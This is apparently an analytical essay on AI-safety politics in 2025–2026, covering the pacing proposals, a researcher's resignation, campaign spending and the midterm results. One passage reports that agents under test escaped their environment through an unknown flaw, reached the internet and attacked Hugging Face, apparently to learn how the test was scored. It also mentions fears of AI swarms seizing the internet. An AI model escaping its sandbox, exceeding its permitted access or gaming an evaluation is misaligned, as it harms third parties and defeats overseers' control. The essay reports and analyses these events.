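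Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, took the case to the general public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises their proposal as a treaty with no end date, under which nations would enforce a ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage its arrival.

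The book also proposes that nobody should own more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring. Eight chips fit in a single server, so the rule would apply to many universities and start-ups that SB 1047 did not cover. An employee of an AI company could hardly support the whole programme and keep working there.

### The staff letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement making a much smaller request, came out in late July and soon had signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to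 "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

The employees who signed the open letter wanted to prepare for a slowdown but took no position on whether one should start now, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, went further than the letter did. Thezvi thought so many people were able to sign because of this distinction and the decision not to spell out the existential threat.

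The signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

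The letter's organisers still included outside organisations such as Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, and a non-profit called Guidelight AI Standards. But nobody could dismiss Pachocki or Amodei as an outsider who did not understand the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, which was easy to do because it did not commit any company to anything. Meta declined to comment.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws. Both models had been made less likely to refuse requests. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that OpenAI believed the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates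 AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

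His accusation that the companies were gambling with people's lives got most of the attention, but The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* also quotes his proposals. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American laboratories to agree to pace their work. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also asked researchers to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He therefore asked for more than the letter's signatories had, but much less than MIRI, because he treated a ban as a temporary measure that might become necessary.

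Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. He told Axios, as reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. He had worked there for only four months, so his posts are better evidence of what AI researchers say in private than of how Anthropic behaves. He left two months before any of his shares would vest, which makes it hard to believe that he was promoting the company's share offering.

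Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger said he was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, only about what a company should do if it believes them. Coxon called Anthropic's decision to stay in the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should take from inside a company.

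### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

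He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
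3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They do not slow development by themselves, but any agreement on pace would need someone to check that companies were keeping it. Amodei admitted that some kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging". Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would need the government's help.

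Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He also defended not having supported the pause letter in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, were worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the letter's request for six months of safety research, but a less convincing one to its other aim of giving governments time to create regulators, since they could have used the three extra years to do so.

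He also attached conditions about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protect American models against theft, so that China could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

### How rivals and governments responded

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, an AI that builds its successor, because that would happen inside the company whether or not customers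 could use the AI.

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Altman replied that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. This reaction was unsurprising, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricted China's supply of chips.

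Trump also wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Yet his government took small steps in the direction Amodei wanted. In September it agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and on 29 September Trump signed a voluntary, non-binding accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

### Who spread the backlash

Many accounts on X attacked Coxon, Amodei and the safety organisations in the same weeks. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was responsible. Using AI tools, he ran keyword searches, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising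 METR and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine predated September but surged after Coxon resigned.

Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political groups the industry supports. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the super PAC Leading the Future and *All-In*, the podcast co-hosted by former White House adviser David Sacks. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who think the fears are industry hype.

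This is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest helped to spread the criticism, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston searched for accounts that were promoting the backlash, so his sample does not show how common the same opinions were among other users. The timing is not conclusive either, because a thread with 173 million views would have provoked many people to respond at once without coordination. The AI tools may also have misread some posts, for example by missing irony.

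Johnston also has a side in the dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI, and says the critics' accusation of a paid campaign applies to both sides. Someone could test this claim by running the same searches on accounts that praised Coxon and counting how many had links to safety organisations or their donors.

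### From an essay to a proposed law

In November, the month of the midterm elections, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limits went well beyond the disclosure rules of SB 53.

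He continued to reject a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports finding no explanation of why Amodei thought AI could be built safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if it was wrong. It also calls on Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If China is his main concern, a pause that China observed would remove it. If he would still refuse, he must be relying on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that careful companies can control it, which MIRI denies.

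thezvi also reported a problem with the evaluators, who had begun work at Anthropic by then. The companies were giving them useful access, but less than an employee's, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators cannot see everything, they may still catch a company that is careless, but they will find it harder to catch one that is hiding something.

### Whether the warnings are a corporate plot

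Many commentators thought that Amodei and Altman were warning about AI for commercial reasons. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 15 October 2026) describes three versions of this theory: the companies are advertising their products, distracting people from present harms or, in the most popular version, seeking rules that shut out smaller rivals. All three were familiar from 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic had far less money at stake.

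The timing looked convenient for Anthropic, which had already confidentially filed a draft prospectus for its share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted. Quartz had interpreted one of Amodei's earlier essays on the dangers of AI as partly an attempt to position his company. But the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation would have made September an obvious time to speak anyway.

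Alexander calls every version of the theory clearly false. He argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, so the fear is not confined to companies that profit from it. But some of Alexander's examples of outside experts are less independent than he suggests. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he left to warn about AI, and Paul Christiano, listed among those who left OpenAI, had joined its board the month before Alexander wrote.

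His evidence about Amodei's past is stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence, of which a 62-page record survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. Amodei cannot have invented a fear in 2026 to sell shares if he had expressed it 13 years earlier. Altman's essay and emails of 2015 are similar evidence, though he wrote the emails while planning a company.

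A sincere warning can still be profitable. Alexander himself retells a story from *The New Yorker* about a policy adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017. When the adviser proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, Greg Brockman kept asking how it would help OpenAI raise money and win. People concerned about safety and people concerned about money worked at the same company, and they could have supported the same public statement for different reasons.

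The claim that such a plot would be stupid is harder to assess. Asking the government to limit a company's main product is an unusual way to attract investors, but Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November after months of warnings, so the warnings evidently did not deter investors much. Nobody knows whether the company would have raised more or less without them.

The accusation of regulatory capture is the most plausible, because it could be true even if nobody is lying. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead, and in September 2026 the leaders were Anthropic and OpenAI. A start-up hoping to catch up would have reason to object. But some of Amodei's other proposals would be expensive for Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass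 stricter laws than the federal one, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that simply wanted to write its own rules would probably have asked for the opposite.

Alexander therefore refutes the claim that company leaders made up the danger, but his critics are right that these leaders could gain from the remedy. Whether a law unfairly protects them depends on what it requires of smaller developers, as it did with SB 1047.

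### How much safety a year's delay has to buy

Accelerationists object to any slowdown, as Goertzel did in 2010, because people would die waiting for AGI's cures. To compare those deaths with the risk of extinction more exactly, suppose that:

- About 8 billion people are alive and 60 million of them, or 0.75%, die each year.
- AGI either kills everyone at once or prevents every death from then on.
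- Every life counts equally, and people not yet born do not count.
- Delay changes the risk from AGI but has no other effects.

Let *p* be the chance of extinction if developers launch AGI now, and *r* the amount by which a year's delay reduces it. If they launch now, a share 1 − *p* of people can expect to survive. If they wait, 0.75% die first, and the share is 0.9925 × (1 − *p* + *r*). The two are equal when

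*r* = (1 − *p*) × 0.0075 / 0.9925

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Fall needed to offset a year's delay | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.04 points | 0.04% |

The higher the risk from AGI, the less a delay has to reduce that risk to be worthwhile, because many of the people who die during the delay would have been killed by AGI anyway. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares can regard a very long delay as doing little harm.

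If Amodei's 25% chance of a very bad outcome referred only to extinction, a two-year delay would have to lower it by about 1.1 percentage points, to just under 24%, to be worthwhile. He expects a year or two to reduce the risk "greatly", so in his view the delay would be well worth it.

The result depends heavily on what AGI would do for people who survive. If it prevented only half of all deaths, the reduction needed would be roughly half as large. If it postponed deaths without extending the normal human lifespan, the reduction needed would be smaller still, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AGI gave them another 10 years on average, while the average person alive has 40 years left, a reduction of about a fifth of a percentage point would be enough, counting years of life instead of lives.

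Bostrom considers the opposite possibility, that AGI greatly extends life. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the risk of annihilation is *x*, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

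This holds for any risk below 97%. That figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't show whether waiting a year would be better. It also depends heavily on its assumptions. With a life expectancy of 60 years after AGI instead of 1,400, the same formula gives a limit of 33%. With Bostrom's original figures, the limit falls to about 44% if people value each future year 3% less than the one before.

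Bostrom's more detailed models compare launch dates, with the risk falling as safety research advances. The best delay in them is usually at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. But the models treat the chance of dying as constant over time. For people with 40 years left on average, that means 2.5% die each year, or about 200 million, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. This simplification matters little over several decades, but it makes a short delay appear to cause more than three times as many deaths as it would. With a 20% risk, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at the models' death rate, but by only 0.6 at the real one.

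Bostrom's preferred strategy in many cases is to move quickly until AGI is technically possible, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could study the actual system. Amodei similarly says that today's models are worth studying, unlike those of 2023. In Bostrom's models, however, all the danger comes at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had deployed the stronger of the two models. If a system can do great harm while researchers are still studying it, the case for rushing to build it so they can study it is much weaker.

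Delay can also increase other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect people against threats such as engineered diseases, so waiting for it leaves them exposed for longer. Any increase in those risks must be subtracted from the benefit of delay. For example, if a year without superintelligence carried a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes, a one-year delay would have to reduce AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points more to compensate.

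Counting future generations changes the answer far more than any of these adjustments. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of its future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had planned to include this perspective but had left it out because of length. His 2026 results therefore apply only to people already alive, and he says they are not a policy recommendation.

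This arithmetic does not show that a slowdown would reduce the risk, and Bostrom lists many ways one could fail. It might come too early and discredit later attempts, or move the work to less careful developers. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. Even an unsuccessful campaign could do damage by provoking AI's supporters into playing down the danger and pushing safety researchers aside. Johnston's analysis suggests that supporters had begun playing down the danger within weeks of Coxon's resignation.

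## Campaign money for and against AI regulation in 2025 and 2026

Congress would have to pass the law that Amodei outlined in November 2026. By then the two sides had spent more than a year and over $70 million trying to influence who would be elected to it.

The contest grew out of an attempt to stop state AI laws. In May 2025 technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to promote a clause in the federal budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1, according to ynet (2026), which retells an investigation by Politico. Almost every Republican senator voted against the clause. A company that sells the same model in 50 states has a fair reason to want a single set of rules, but the clause included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

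### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future with promises of more than $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the group threatened to run attack advertisements against candidates whose policies would "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

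The plan copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry collects a very large sum, uses it to punish candidates who want rules it dislikes, and supports friendly candidates from both parties.

Leading the Future raised money more slowly than its launch suggested. It had raised just over $50 million by the end of 2025, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. By 14 October 2026 it had $75.98 million, a little over half of the $140 million it had once announced, according to the filing described in Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, so three households supplied nearly all of it.

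### The groups that opposed it

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. It consists of a non-profit called Public First Action and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

Anthropic gave the non-profit $40 million in two equal gifts. Sledge reports that the company barred it from spending the money on elections, but this condition probably matters less than it seems. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the non-profit passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Even if that $10 million came entirely from other donors, Anthropic's gifts would have made it easier to spare, because they could pay for the non-profit's other work. Dario Amodei gave $1 million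 of his own money to the bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed more than $2 million.

Two newer groups focused on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with support from tech workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include Rob Flaherty from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, announced $4 million in spending in October 2026. Gage classes both groups as left-wing populist, so totals for "pro-safety" spending include money from people who may not worry about extinction.

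Each side presented itself as responding to the other. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic hadn't promoted state laws. Public First set out to counter Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began giving because he feared a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten politicians into silence. Distrust had similarly led to the founding of new AI companies after 2015.

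### Accusations against Anthropic and the non-profits

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the technology he was building. Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state laws that was damaging start-ups.

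Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving slowly. He pointed out that SB 53 spared smaller companies, and said that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because so many were its customers. The text of SB 53 supports him on the main point, since a law that leaves most start-ups alone does little to protect Anthropic from them. Sacks was right that the company wanted state laws, but support for state regulation went far beyond Anthropic, as 99 senators had just voted to let states keep their laws.

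In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, McHugh, Sutton and colleagues describe Sacks as still worried about regulatory capture the day after the 2026 election.

OpenAI's critics also had to answer questions about their backers. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, by then a lawyer at Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena from OpenAI, which was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI demanded his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI, including the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, reported similar demands.

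Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for such efforts. Calvin said Musk had no part in Encode's work. Joshua Achiam, who ran OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by saying so.

Kwon's question about funding was fair in a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, one of the world's richest men, who had once given the Future of Life Institute $10 million. But it does not explain why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages to legislators. Answering such a demand takes a small non-profit money and time whatever the answer is, so the subpoenas could discourage criticism even if OpenAI did not intend that.

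More broadly, Sacks argued that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. After the warnings of September 2026, the *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult", and in a memo the White House accused it of caring more about shrimp than about families.

Several effective altruists answered criticism of the movement in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that people can honestly misread the movement's ideas because they are strange, and that it should explain them better. He denied that effective altruism is the same as AI safety, arguing that global health and development have received much more of its money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to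 donate part of their income, defended the movement's lack of a leader or spokesperson but admitted that its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

Robinson's point about money is a good answer to the claim that the movement exists to promote fear of AI. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, because a movement can spend most of its money on malaria and still pay for much of the campaign for AI rules. The lack of a leader does not refute him either, since organisations that share a large donor, such as Coefficient Giving, can end up pursuing the same policy without anyone giving orders. Sacks's phrase is still an exaggeration, because it treats groups with a shared interest as one organisation, and the donors on his own side were equally concentrated.

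### Alex Bores's defeat

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first big target and promised to keep him out of the House of Representatives. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety, was running in the primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other pro-safety groups brought the total on his side to $19 million. On 23 June 2026 Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

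Lasher then told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. So although Bores lost, as the super PAC had wanted, the winner supported similar policies. The super PAC did not publicly celebrate, and in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. Calvin was not a neutral observer, but his reading is plausible because Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

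Bores lost the primary despite having more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. He might have won without the attacks, or lost by more without Public First's support, so the result does not show how much either side's spending mattered.

Kovacevich thought that the networks were also spending to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they led a push for regulation without the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help. At $8 million per opponent, the roughly $28 million that the pro-industry groups reported spending would have paid for only three campaigns, but the threat of attack could influence any legislator who feared being one of the three. Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left as one that politicians did not seem particularly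 afraid of.

### Donors withdraw and the safety groups overtake

Leading the Future also lost support because of the primary. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the super PAC took in no new donations in the third quarter. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

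In July, Axios had described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. By election day they had spent more, although the published totals differ a good deal:

| Source of the count | Groups for stricter rules | Groups for lighter rules | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, cited by Gage | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | Spending for or against candidates, from federal filings to 6 November |
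| NDTV Profit | Over $63 million (Public First alone, by its own count) | At least $54 million (Leading the Future alone) | The two networks' midterm spending |

A third count, by the writer Molly White, puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her total does not separate the two sides' spending.

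Part of the difference comes from what people count as spending. Leading the Future had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, some of which had not yet spent it. Counting both a transfer and the advertisement it later paid for would count the same money twice. A federal tally of candidate spending also leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's race, in which Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

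The figures of $44.4 million and $27.9 million are the most useful for comparing the two sides because both use the same definition. They are not quite final, since committees had until 3 December to report on the campaign's last weeks. They also leave out most of what AI investors spent on politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. Less than half of this money went to Leading the Future. The safety groups therefore outspent the industry's specialised AI committees, but not the AI industry as a whole.

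Both sides' campaign money was small next to that of Elon Musk, the biggest donor. His gifts totalled $486 million, according to December filings cited in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Only two of the 40 candidates he substantially supported won.

### The November results

Democrats took control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, gaining at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. The AI groups had these records:

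| Group | Record | Which races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races uncalled | Mostly safe seats |
| Public First | 10 of 17 candidates elected | Democrats mostly won, Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All 6 targets lost | All Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | All 5 general-election targets lost | Four Republicans and one Democrat |

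Leading the Future backed the most winners because so many of its candidates were going to win anyway. A committee that gave only to safe incumbents could have an almost perfect record without changing any result. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that just 5% of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Among such races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The network also backed losing Republicans in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

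Public First did better with Democrats. Its winners include Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. But Republicans it supported in Texas, Alabama and Florida lost. One of them, Scott Singer, lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had helped in the primary.

The pattern fits the national swing to the Democrats much better than it fits the candidates' views on AI. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done well too. The swing also makes it less impressive that the populists' targets lost in all 11 attempts, because nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio counts twice because both groups opposed him. The swing cannot explain the defeat of the one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, a congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is the most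 interesting case for anyone who thinks the money worked, though it is only one race.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Her figures are good evidence that large sums could not overcome the swing, but weaker evidence about AI in particular, because cryptocurrency committees supplied about two-thirds of the $250 million.

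### Jobs, children and data centres

The winning campaigns focused more on everyday problems than on extinction. ynet attributes the safety side's success to this shift from an abstract fear to lost jobs, children's safety online and, above all, data centres that use a lot of electricity and make noise near people's homes. It reports that 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres in this cycle, compared with none from 2020 to 2024. The campaigners seem to have concluded, like Trippenbach and colleagues, that concrete harms worry people more than extinction does.

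A few winning candidates did talk about extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked technology billionaires who build bunkers and warn that their own products might end humanity. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, which he described as the existential crisis of our time. He beat a Republican who had about $1 million of support from a pro-AI group. These campaigns suggest that candidates can raise the subject and still win, but not that raising it gains them votes.

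Voters had a more direct say on data centres, deciding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. Communities that hold such votes are also likely to be ones where people are already angry. Still, opposition is not confined to Ohio, as 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

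It is harder to say whether AI decided many votes for Congress. In the same exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. AI and data centres ranked only 19th among issues in a *New York Times*/Siena survey cited in The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), and nearly 40% of voters in exit polls named the economy as their top concern. These results are compatible, because many people will say that AI matters to them if a pollster asks about it directly, but most of them put other issues first when they have to choose. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, also named the Iran war and its domestic effects as leading factors.

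The data-centre votes may slow AI development more than anything the super PACs achieved, because companies that cannot build enough data centres have less computing power for training. Texas is one of the largest markets for new data centres, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has said she will keep a moratorium on approvals until the legislature adds protections for water supplies and household electricity bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face*. But a local refusal does nothing to make the systems that are built safer, and it can just move construction elsewhere. Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia around the time of the votes.

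### What the donors received

The super PAC Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Florida candidate who won and then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. It also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. These choices suggest that the super PAC had begun to value good relations with likely winners over agreement on AI.

Even so, its money may help it prevent legislation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats had 47 seats before the election, so a gain of nine would still leave them needing Republican support. Blocking a law therefore requires persuading far fewer senators than passing one. However, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending.

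Both networks say they will continue, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million for 2028. The Democratic Party has already responded to such outside money. Libnanews reports that to join the party's 2028 debates, presidential candidates must agree to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and politically active non-profits, even advertisements that help their own campaigns. The party cannot stop the groups from running them.

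## Whether the warnings have reduced money for AI research

In 2015 Robert Atkinson said that talk of extinction could dry up research funding, and in January 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, complained that such talk was scaring people away from investing. More than ten years of figures are now available to test these claims.

### What would support the accusation

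The accusation is that warnings about AI cause research to get less money than it would have got without them. A fall in investment soon after a prominent warning would support this, especially if investors withdrew most from the kind of AI that the warning was about. A government cutting a research budget and naming the danger as its reason would also support it.

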